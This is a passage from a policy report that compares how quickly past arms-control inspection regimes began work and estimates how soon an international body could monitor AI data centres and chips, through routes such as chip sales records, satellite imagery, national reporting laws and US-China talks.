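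Sources date the IAEA's first inspection, at a small research reactor in Norway, to either 1961 or 1962. The agency's own chronology, *Years in Review* (Wedekind, 1997), gives 1961. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives 1962, as does the head of Norway's nuclear regulator, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. The later date is more likely, because the agency's board approved the rules for inspectors only in June 1961.

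| Regime | Agreement to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspection | Agreement to first inspection | Agreement to broad coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 9 months | about 5 years | 5–6 years | about 22 years |
| OPCW | 4.3 years | 1 month | 4.4 years | 8.5 years |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 9 months |
| UN inspectors in Iraq | days | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 3.5 years |
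| Iran deal | 6 months | none | 6 months | 6 months |

Four of the five regimes began inspecting within six weeks of gaining the legal power to do so. The OPCW took more than four years to begin inspecting, but almost all of that time was spent on ratification.

### Two parties and a complete list of sites

The INF Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 December 1987, and an attached memorandum listed every site, 130 Soviet and 31 American, with coordinates, diagrams and the technical details of each missile. The treaty required each side to carry out its initial inspections between 30 and 90 days after entry into force. *First American Inspections* recounts that the American and Soviet teams set off on the thirtieth day. They finished on 29 August 1988.

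The United States had begun preparing for inspections before ratification. President Reagan ordered a new inspection agency on 15 January 1988, according to *A New Treaty, a New Agency*, a chapter in a history of the American inspections. The agency began with 40 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, but it had trained 20 teams by July. It recruited former military attachés, linguists and officers from missile units, some of whom had helped to negotiate the treaty. In June it rehearsed a Soviet visit at a missile depot in Alabama.

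The seven months between signature and first inspection followed several years of work on the rules. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, and the two sides had argued since 1980 about how to verify limits on these missiles. An agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986 had already let small teams of officers inspect large military exercises in Europe, and states used it five times in 1987.

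The United States and China could copy much of this for AI. They could attach a list of data centres to an agreement, settle the inspection procedures in its text, and train teams before the agreement took effect. Twenty American teams covered 130 sites in 60 days. At that pace, the same number of teams could visit each of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts once in less than eight months.

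This calculation is too optimistic about AI monitoring for two reasons. INF inspectors counted and measured missiles that were several metres long, whereas a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips. The missiles also belonged to armed forces under orders to cooperate, while most large data centres belong to companies, which might challenge an inspection in court or try to limit what inspectors see.

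An AI body would also have a harder time finding staff. The American agency was able to bring in officers from other military posts. Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI body that paid 250 inspectors $500,000 each would spend $125 million a year on their pay, about 90% of the CTBT Commission's entire budget for 2025. It could save money by hiring mostly technicians who can count chips and check seals, with a small group of specialists to handle computing logs.

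### Preparation during a long ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and needed 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. By mid-April 1997 it had 74, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1997). The 1996 test ban treaty would have entered into force long ago under a similar rule.

A preparatory commission used the interval to recruit staff and draft rules. The OPCW had 350 staff at the end of 1997, double the number at entry into force, according to OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Its members first met in May 1997 and within three weeks adopted many of the commission's recommendations, along with a policy on protecting confidential information. Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* reports that Russia attended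 only as an observer because it had not yet ratified. The OPCW therefore started work without the country with the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons. Russia had joined by December, when the members elected it to the executive council.

By the end of December, inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, even though governments were slow to supply the information they needed. Each member had to declare its weapons and relevant chemical plants within 30 days, but only 31 of 87 states (36%) did so on time. Eight months after entry into force, 32 of 105 members had still declared nothing, and many of the declarations received were incomplete. Scher and Thiergart allow less than a year for a register of chips and data centres. That therefore looks optimistic for a complete register, but it may be enough for one that lets inspectors start.

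The OPCW's quick start also gives little indication of how soon a new body could begin inspecting companies. Only 594 of its 7,565 inspector days in 1997, or 8%, went to checks on peaceful chemical activity, such as industrial plants. The rest went to weapons, mostly in the United States, where inspectors stayed permanently at three sites to watch the government destroy its stockpile. An AI monitoring body would deal mainly with private companies from its first day, since they run most of the sites it would want to see.

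Even so, the OPCW is probably the best model for a body with many members. Ratification takes years, but a preparatory commission can spend that time on recruitment, training and rules. An AI agreement could have one too, if its members paid for it before ratification.

### Coercion and an existing inspectorate

The UN inspectors in Iraq started faster than any of the others, but an AI agreement could not reproduce the conditions. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire. The Council created a special commission for missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which sent the first team in May 1991. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification, treats inspections imposed by the Security Council separately from those agreed between two states. No one could impose inspections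 on the United States or China in this way. A serious AI accident might make governments more willing to accept inspectors quickly, but they would still have to agree.

Iraq also shows how much longer continuous monitoring takes to set up than a first visit. The inspectors arrived within six weeks, but their long-term monitoring system did not start provisional operation until late 1994, three and a half years after the Council's resolution. Part of the reason was that Iraq, though coerced into admitting inspectors, refused to accept the monitoring plan until late 1993.

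The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's declared sites for decades before the 2015 deal gave it more access and new limits to check. The extra checks began six months after the agreement, mostly because Iran needed that time to remove equipment and reduce its uranium stocks, which the IAEA had to confirm before other states lifted sanctions. The six months are a poor guide to how long it takes to set up an inspectorate, because the IAEA already had one. The deal itself came 13 years after an Iranian opposition group exposed the secret nuclear programme.

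No international agency inspects data centres today, so an AI agreement could have this advantage only if governments built up an inspectorate first, or gave the task to national bodies that already know the technology.

### Why the IAEA took five years

The IAEA had a founding statute, a headquarters and a budget by the end of 1957, but it did not inspect anything until 1962. Fischer, who helped negotiate the statute and worked at the agency for more than two decades, describes a dispute over what inspections should cover. The United States wanted strong safeguards in principle, while India opposed them with Soviet support. In June 1958 the board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to delay creating a safeguards division.

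The United States also weakened the IAEA's position by agreeing in 1958 that Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European states, would inspect its own members. This kept the agency out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support the inspections, which was to keep watch on West Germany.

The statute gave the agency the right to inspect but left most of the details open, so the board had to negotiate them one by one. It approved one-off rules for a Japanese research reactor in January 1959 and a general system for small reactors two years later. The rules for inspectors took 18 months of discussion. They required at least a week's notice of an ordinary visit and let a state reject any inspector it did not want. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea that foreigners working for an international agency could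 enter their most advanced laboratories. AI companies and their governments are likely to react similarly.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards work sped up after the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in June 1963. A year later, the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 it had agreements with 32 states, covering 82 facilities, and its safeguards budget had more than tripled in five years. It did not hold its first training course for inspectors until 1969, seven years after its first inspection.

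The International Atomic Energy Agency got some early practice at American sites. In 1962 the United States invited it to try out its procedures on four reactors, and in 1967 ten inspectors tested their accounting methods at a plant that reprocessed used fuel. Governments could offer a few data centres for similar trials before they agree on anything binding.

### Inspectors, sensors and the Uppsala data

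The five cases suggest that inspectors can start work at declared sites within months, but only if the agreement already sets the rules for visits and either lists the sites or provides a way to obtain a list. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both did this in long annexes. The IAEA statute did not, and its inspectors started about five years after it entered into force. An agreement that creates an AI body but leaves the procedures for later would probably lead to a similar delay.

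The evidence on sensors is thinner but supports the same conclusion. The Commission needed more than nine years to certify half of the nuclear-test network, even with the stations it inherited. The inspectors in Iraq waited much longer for their monitoring system than for their first visit.

A multilateral AI body would probably depend on remote monitoring more than these examples suggest. Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms, or provisions for checking compliance, from treaties dated between 1959 and 2015. They found that inspectors who work for an institution use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Their analysis came from a two-day event in April 2026, where researchers studied the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University.

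Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analysed the same 99 mechanisms and give enough figures to work out who carries out the inspections:

| Who inspects | Treaties between two states | Treaties among several states |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

The remote monitoring result rests on small numbers. Only 21 mechanisms in the table use institutional inspectors. Even if all 21 included remote monitoring, a ratio of eight to one would mean that no more than nine of the 78 mechanisms in which states inspect each other included it. Reclassifying a handful of mechanisms could change the ratio a lot. Leklem and Maheshwari also count 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues count 31. The direction of the result is still plausible, because an institution with a limited staff and sites in many countries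 has a strong reason to install cameras.

Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, in which inspectors look into a suspected violation, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. A two-country AI agreement might start sooner, but an institution's findings would probably be more credible to other states in a dispute.

For AI, Leklem and Maheshwari propose relying mainly on a monitoring network that uses sources such as power-grid data and chip export records, with anomalies triggering on-site inspections. The history of the other regimes suggests starting with inspections and building the network afterward. Some of the network could also start early if governments agreed to share the data that electricity companies and customs offices already collect.

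The Uppsala database describes the kinds of checks that treaties allow, but its published findings do not include how soon inspectors arrived. The findings can therefore help predict what an AI inspection body would look like, but not when it would start work.

### Agreements that never got inspectors

All five regimes in the comparison eventually began inspections, so an average of their start-up times leaves out agreements under which inspections never began.

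The Biological Weapons Convention, the most important of these, opened for signature in 1972 and has never had an inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which other states learned about from defectors. Governments later negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets, as Wasil and colleagues note. That objection would be at least as strong for AI inspections.

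The test ban treaty's on-site inspections, which no state can yet request, are another example. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal, and three years of talks produced no agreement. If we count from the American proposal, the IAEA's first inspection took 16 years.

Leaving out regimes that are still waiting for their first inspection makes a large difference to the average. For the five regimes that have begun inspections, the median time from agreement to first inspection is seven months, the figure for the INF Treaty. Adding the Biological Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty's on-site inspections, both still waiting, raises the median to 4.4 years, the figure for the OPCW. A mean can't be calculated for all seven because two of the waits have no end date. Seven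 cases chosen by hand can't give a precise estimate, but they show how easily the choice of cases can change an estimate from months to years.

Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* is a better starting point for a careful forecast. Its dataset covers every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. A forecaster could use it to estimate how often proposals become binding before asking how quickly inspections follow.

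The five regimes are also unusually strong. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley et al., 2026) uses the Uppsala data to score the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as inspectors' access and whether a state can refuse a visit. The INF Treaty (53.7) and the Iran deal (48.8), two of the fast cases in the comparison, have two of the four highest scores. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences mean little, but this gap is wide.

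They conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the weapons' danger does. Dangerous weapons tend to get stricter checks, by about 14 points on average, but for equally dangerous weapons, agreements among many states have weaker checks than agreements between two. A worldwide AI agreement would therefore probably start with weaker checks than one between the United States and China, however dangerous governments thought AI was.

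Inspections that began quickly have not always lasted. The UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, after seven years. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, little more than two years after the extra checks began, and Iran then cut back its cooperation. The INF inspections, however, lasted their full 13 years. The IAEA and the OPCW, which started slowly, are still inspecting, despite the funding crises of 2026.

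In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends building an incomplete AI system early, with legal powers that governments could extend later.

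That advice carries a risk, because weak systems miss things. The IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while the agency was inspecting its declared sites, and governments strengthened the system only after learning this in 1991. A limited AI body that published reassuring reports about declared data centres could create the same false confidence, so it would need to state which sites and activities it had not checked.

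## Starting sooner from national data and institutions

Governments and companies already hold much of the information that an AI monitoring body would collect. If a group of states agreed to share it, they could probably have a partial register of the largest data centres within three to twelve months. A new body with its own inspectors would probably need one to two and a half years to register sites and inspect a first group. The faster approach would be less independent, because most of the data would come from the states and companies being monitored.

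### Stations that host states run

The nuclear-test network already works this way for more than a third of its facilities, the 120 auxiliary seismic stations that host states run and pay for. The 50 primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, while the auxiliary stations send theirs on request, mostly to help analysts locate an event that the primary stations have already detected.

The Commission pays only for what it needs to receive and trust the auxiliary data. According to the CTBTO, this typically includes the computers that connect a station to the network, devices such as backup power supplies, and data transmission. Other states sometimes help the host with the remaining costs.

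This division of costs has worked fairly well. In 2024, auxiliary stations delivered 84.1% of their data and primary stations 87.8%, a difference of about two weeks of data per station over the year. The type of equipment seems to matter more than who pays, because delivery from Commission-supported stations ranged from 84.5% for underwater stations to 97.5% for infrasound stations. But these averages cover only certified stations, and most of those still awaiting certification are auxiliary, so host funding has probably worked somewhat less well than it would appear from the 84.1% average.

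States also do some of the analysis themselves, through National Data Centres that receive data from Vienna. The Commission gives the centres software, training and some equipment. Since 2021 it has upgraded the software so that the centres can more easily combine the network's data with recordings from their own stations and from other networks. A government that doubts a result from Vienna can therefore check it against data that the Commission does not control.

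Data centre operators could follow the auxiliary model by keeping computing records at their own expense and handing over part of them on request. The monitoring body would pay for the tools that authenticate the records. However, an AI operator would have more motive to falsify records than a station operator does, because it would be recording its own activity, and there would be no neighbouring station whose recording could expose a false one.

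### National institutes and reporting laws

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes that test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. In 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of these institutes (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The British and American institutes had already planned at least one joint test and discussed exchanging staff.

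The institutes could pool their test results and what companies tell them about planned training runs. They would have to agree on common methods, and companies would have to let them share confidential findings with other governments. Belfield thinks companies have a reason to cooperate, because a shared system would save them from giving the same information to many governments. Institutes that already work together could exchange their first results within a few months.

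These results would show what a model can do, but not where its developer keeps its chips or whether a larger model is in training. China is not in the network, and an institute can test only the models it has access to.

Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps. Belfield sorts the duties that governments were placing on AI companies in 2024 into four groups:

- notifying the government before a very large training run;
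- describing how they protect the model from theft;
- reporting large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers;
- sharing the results of safety tests.

The reports on data centres would be the most useful to a monitoring body. The United States had asked for them under a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, four months after Belfield's paper appeared. A body that relied on national rules could lose a source of data just as quickly.

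The remaining laws focus on models and incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the EU within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The company must also report serious incidents. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A shared system could also include reports made under Illinois law.

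Officials could collect the published documents in a few weeks. Sharing the confidential ones would take longer, perhaps a year. The AI Act allows EU authorities to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that sign a confidentiality agreement, but an American state cannot make a treaty and would probably need help from Washington. Even a complete exchange would leave out military systems, which the AI Act does not cover, and most information about where compute is located.

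### Chip sales, cloud customers and satellite images

Sales records are a better source on compute because so few companies make the chips. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that TSMC manufactures about 90% of those. If so, Nvidia's records would cover most AI chips, and TSMC's could confirm most of those. Nuclear suppliers are much less concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

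The United States and Taiwan would have to agree on which sales their companies report and how to keep prices and customers' names confidential. The companies already keep these records, so a first set of totals by country could be ready in three to six months.

Sales records show the first buyer, who may not be the final one. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The records of American and Taiwanese companies will probably also cover a falling share of China's compute. Alibaba says it is training its next main model on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

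Export licences would add information about particular countries, but with large gaps. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a republished news report. If that is right, the licence files would leave out American companies' data centres in those countries.

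Export controls also discourage honest declarations. A Chinese company that obtained chips illegally would not declare them if the United States could use the declaration to punish its supplier. An agreement to share chip records would therefore need a rule on whether governments may use the records to enforce export controls.

**Customer checks.** Cloud providers know who rents their chips and for how long, because they bill for it. Fist estimates that the large American cloud companies use about 70% of Nvidia's chips. They train their own models on many of these, so checks on customers would cover less than 70%.

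Governments would have to agree on how carefully providers must identify customers and what size of job they must report. They would also have to let someone compare customers across providers, because a customer might split a training run among several of them to avoid the reporting limit. At the H100's rated speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2.8 million chip-hours. Divided equally among ten providers, that is only about 390 chips from each for a month, which would not look unusual. Splitting a run this way would be technically difficult today. Large providers could probably report their biggest customers within six months, and comparing customers across providers might take a year. The checks would still miss developers who own their chips, and a customer could evade them by using a shell company.

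**Satellite images** are the fastest route because nobody has to agree to their use. Anyone can buy commercial images, and analysts could list many of the largest sites within one to three months. The images would miss many smaller sites and could not show which chips a building contains. US licences let the government limit what American satellite companies photograph, so a monitoring body should buy images from companies in several countries.

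### Evaluators inside companies and an observatory on public clusters

None of these sources shows what a company is doing with a model it has not released, but outside evaluators working inside the company might. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed admitting such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

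Embedded evaluators could learn early that a large training run had begun or that a company had ignored its own safety rules. They could probably report within a few months of starting work, but the value of their reports would depend on their contracts with the companies. A company might restrict which computing logs they see, or require its approval before they tell a government anything. Evaluators would also see nothing at companies that did not invite them.

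The INF Treaty set up a stronger version of this arrangement. Leklem and Maheshwari recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both groups worked for their own governments, and the treaty guaranteed their access. An evaluator whom a company invites, and perhaps pays, has much less protection if the findings are unwelcome.

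The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could be another source of information from inside companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. If the auditors used a common format, governments could compare the companies, perhaps within a year. But the accord has no legal force, and foreign governments would need a separate agreement to see the audits. No Chinese company signed it, nor did Amazon or Microsoft, which own a large share of the world's AI compute.

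Publicly funded computing clusters could start sooner because they have fewer commercial secrets to protect. Under one proposal, they would form an observatory that publishes chip readings, such as power use, temperature and clock speed, labeled with what the chips were doing at the time. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer would be a good place to begin. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, a model whose data and weights are public.

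Other researchers could use the labelled readings to test how reliably they can tell training from other kinds of work. The operators would have to agree on a format and get their users' consent. Because the chips already produce the readings, the first data could appear in three to six months.

Europe's Galileo navigation satellites failed for about a week in July 2019, and within about two months volunteers had set up an independent system to monitor them. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone. AI chips are harder to monitor this way because their readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator shares them. The operator also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send false ones.

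An observatory would include only clusters that hardly anyone worries about. Its value would be in testing methods, as GSETT's was in seismology. Researchers could find out how easily an operator can disguise a training run before any government has to rely on the answer.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, held formal talks on its risks in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed them in 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to the new talks at a summit in Beijing in May, and that former American officials valued the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The first new round was held in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).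 The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). US officials announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). United Daily News reported that the next round would be on 27 November (2026, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

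In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After a further summit in Shenzhen, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

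This last agreement illustrates how far the talks are from monitoring. It did not appear in any written statement after the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

The incident line could provide useful information as soon as it opens, though only about events that one side chose to report. Monitoring compute would need a further agreement, perhaps to exchange lists of data centres above a certain size. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged a list of 161 sites with the INF Treaty, but only after years of negotiation. If both leaders wanted such lists, their officials could probably produce first versions in six to twelve months. Each side would then check the other's list against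 its own intelligence, and other countries would learn only what the two chose to tell them.

Holding the talks inside the trade negotiations gives them regular meetings and officials with direct access to both presidents, but it also exposes them to trade disputes. They have survived at least one serious dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but Xi still called at the summit for closer coordination on AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

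VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. While he is president, an exchange between the two countries is probably easier to achieve than an international body.

### Comparing the routes

The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from the day the necessary parties agree or, for satellite images, from when someone pays for the work.

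| Route | First useful data | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 1–3 months | High, with suppliers in several countries | Large sites worldwide, but not their chips |
| Chip sales and export records | 3–6 months | Medium, because sellers report on buyers | Most new chips, but not smuggled or many Chinese-made ones |
| Cloud customer checks | 6–12 months | Medium, because providers report on customers | Rented compute only |
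| AI institutes | 3–6 months | Medium, because governments test companies' models | Models that member institutes can test |
| Reporting laws | Weeks for public documents, about a year for confidential ones | Low, because developers report on themselves | Civilian models in the EU and some US states |
| Embedded evaluators and audits | 3–12 months | Low to medium, depending on the contract | Companies that volunteer |
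| Public observatory | 3–6 months | Medium, because operators supply data that anyone can study | Public clusters only |
| US-China exchange | 6–12 months | Medium, because rivals check each other | Two countries with much of the world's frontier compute |

The most useful combination for a first register would be satellite images, chip sales and cloud records, which all concern compute and come from different parties. A group of allied governments could combine them without waiting for China, although the register would cover China much less completely than the allies. Embedded evaluators and AI institutes would add information about what companies do with the compute, which is harder to get otherwise.

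### Can states and companies report on themselves?

A serious objection to starting from national data is that a government or company that wanted to break an AI agreement would leave the site that mattered most out of its declarations. The other declarations could be entirely accurate, and a register built from them would look reassuring. There are several partial answers to this objection.

With cross-checks, a violator would have to falsify records held by several parties. Suppose manufacturers report selling 100,000 chips to buyers in one country. Owners there declare 85,000, and customs records show that 5,000 were re-exported. That leaves 10,000 chips unexplained, enough to fill a 10-megawatt data centre. Running for a month at the H100's rated speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the commonly proposed threshold for a training run. The monitoring body could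 then ask that country where the missing chips were.

Fist describes a way to detect tampering with computing logs. A company can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a log and publish the fingerprint while keeping the log secret. If an inspector later asks for the log, the fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered it since. Companies could start publishing fingerprints before any agreement exists. But a fingerprint can't show that the original log was accurate.

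Even a few random inspections would make false declarations riskier. Suppose there are 500 declared sites and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. If ten sites had made false declarations, inspectors would have about a 65% chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year. If only one had, the chance would be 10% in the first year and about 41% over five years. Catching a false declaration also depends on inspectors recognising it during the visit. Random visits are therefore a good defence against widespread under-reporting but a weak one against a single hidden project, and they don't help find undeclared sites.

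**Non-interference.** Governments could also promise not to obstruct each other's national technical means, such as satellites. Leklem and Maheshwari found ten clauses of this kind in the Uppsala database, along with seven that ban concealment, all in treaties between two states. An AI agreement among many states with such a clause would be new. Its members might promise, for example, not to disguise the cooling and power equipment of large data centres. They would give up little, since no inspector would have to enter a building, but the promise would mostly help states with good satellites and intelligence services. Other states would have to buy commercial images or trust their allies.

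Someone still has to act on a suspicious finding. Leklem and Maheshwari note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. They propose that unexplained compute should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. A country could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but other states would then know it had something it did not want them to see.

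Together, these measures would probably catch careless or widespread misreporting. They would be much less effective against a powerful state that built one secret cluster with its own chips, because foreign manufacturers would have no sales to report. Other governments would then depend on their intelligence services, as they would without a monitoring body.

### Growing into a treaty body, or replacing one

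Belfield describes how national institutions could develop into an international agency. National institutes would first test models together and agree on common methods. Governments would turn those methods into shared standards at international summits, and a small agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised. Trial audits of data centres would come last. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades, but each step would be useful even if the next one never happened.

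National data would lead more naturally to an agency like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which mainly checks how well countries supervise their own airlines, than to one like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites itself. An aviation-style agency would need fewer inspectors and would not have to enter private data centres. That might be enough for countries with small AI industries. But the United States and China would probably not accept each other's regulators as a substitute for site inspections, because each government has a strong interest in the success of its own companies.

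Belfield also suggests persuading countries to join by letting only those that meet the agency's standards import advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for countries that depend on imports, but a weaker one for China. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build up its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind, so China may still have some incentive to join for now.

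A partial arrangement can also delay a stronger one. In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom would inspect its own members, which kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe for twenty years. Similarly, a group of allies might accept each other's national reports on AI and see no need for outside inspectors. Other countries would then have a good reason to refuse inspectors too.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a milder warning. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about matters such as laboratories and outbreaks of disease, with no organisation to verify them, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The declarations did not cause this, since governments later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but they did not lead to inspections either. The White House accord could likewise fail to lead to inspections of AI if governments and companies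 came to treat audits as sufficient.

States could reduce this risk when they first agree to share data. They could give a small secretariat the right to question any declaration and publish a list of what the shared data do not cover. They could also set a date for the first trial inspections and fund them in advance. These terms matter because temporary arrangements can last a long time. The CTBT Commission has been "preparatory" for thirty years, and states that have not ratified the treaty receive its data without having to accept on-site inspections.

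## Setting the schedule against the pace of AI progress

If states signed an AI monitoring agreement in January 2027, they could have a partial register of large data centres within a year and a basic inspectorate by 2028 or 2029. They probably could not check what the chips in those data centres compute until 2031 at the earliest. Several companies and forecasters expect AI systems to take over most AI research between 2028 and 2032, so the strongest checks would probably arrive too late or only just in time. The slowest prominent forecast puts human-level AI around 2050, and in that case even a build-out as slow as the nuclear-test network's might be fast enough.

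### Three schedules from one signature

The "IMS clock" is the network's history shifted forward to start in January 2027. The table compares it with two other schedules, one built from the component estimates and one that starts from national data.

| Schedule | First useful data | Fuller system | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS clock | August 2028 | 25% of facilities certified in 2034, 73% in 2039, 89% in 2050 | The body inherits as much as the Commission did and meets similar delays |
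| Component estimates | January 2028 to May 2029 | Checks on what chips compute: 2031 to early 2033 with devices fitted to existing chips, mid-2032 to early 2035 with new chips | The agreement binds on signature, governments treat it as urgent, and hardware work starts at once |
| National data | April 2027 to January 2028 | None, because shared records can't show what chips compute | A group of allies agrees to share data, and most owners report honestly |

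An AI monitoring body would probably progress more slowly than the IMS at first, because it would start with less already in place, and faster in the final stages, because it might not need the last few reluctant governments.

The component schedule would slip if the agreement needed ratification. Ratifying a treaty between two states might add six months, as it did for the INF Treaty. If the founders had to wait for dozens of ratifications, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the first inspections would move to about mid-2031.

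This schedule also assumes a workforce of thousands, which does not exist. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Tim Fist said that fewer than 50 people were working on the engineering, though many thousands have relevant skills, such as testing whether chips resist tampering. Allowing a year or two for recruitment seems reasonable and would move the checks on existing chips to between 2032 and 2035.

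Fist thinks a makeshift system is possible within 12 months, using human inspections and the security features already on chips, though he calls those features easy to break. He estimates that it would take about 10,000 inspections a year to be 90% confident that the world's 20 million or so AI chips are where their owners say they are. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year.

Only the national-data schedule is independent of the signature, since allies could begin before it. There is some evidence that outside data adds to what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and the activity visible from space.

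### How fast AI is moving

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In its January 2026 results, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four.

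Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in a test in March 2026. METR considers longer readings unreliable with its current tasks, only 31 of 228 of which take eight hours or more. Extrapolating from 16 hours to January 2028 gives about three and a half working weeks if the horizon doubles every seven months, 18 weeks if it doubles every four months, and nearly a year and a half if it doubles every 89 days. These estimates differ too much to show whether a monitoring body would be ready in time.

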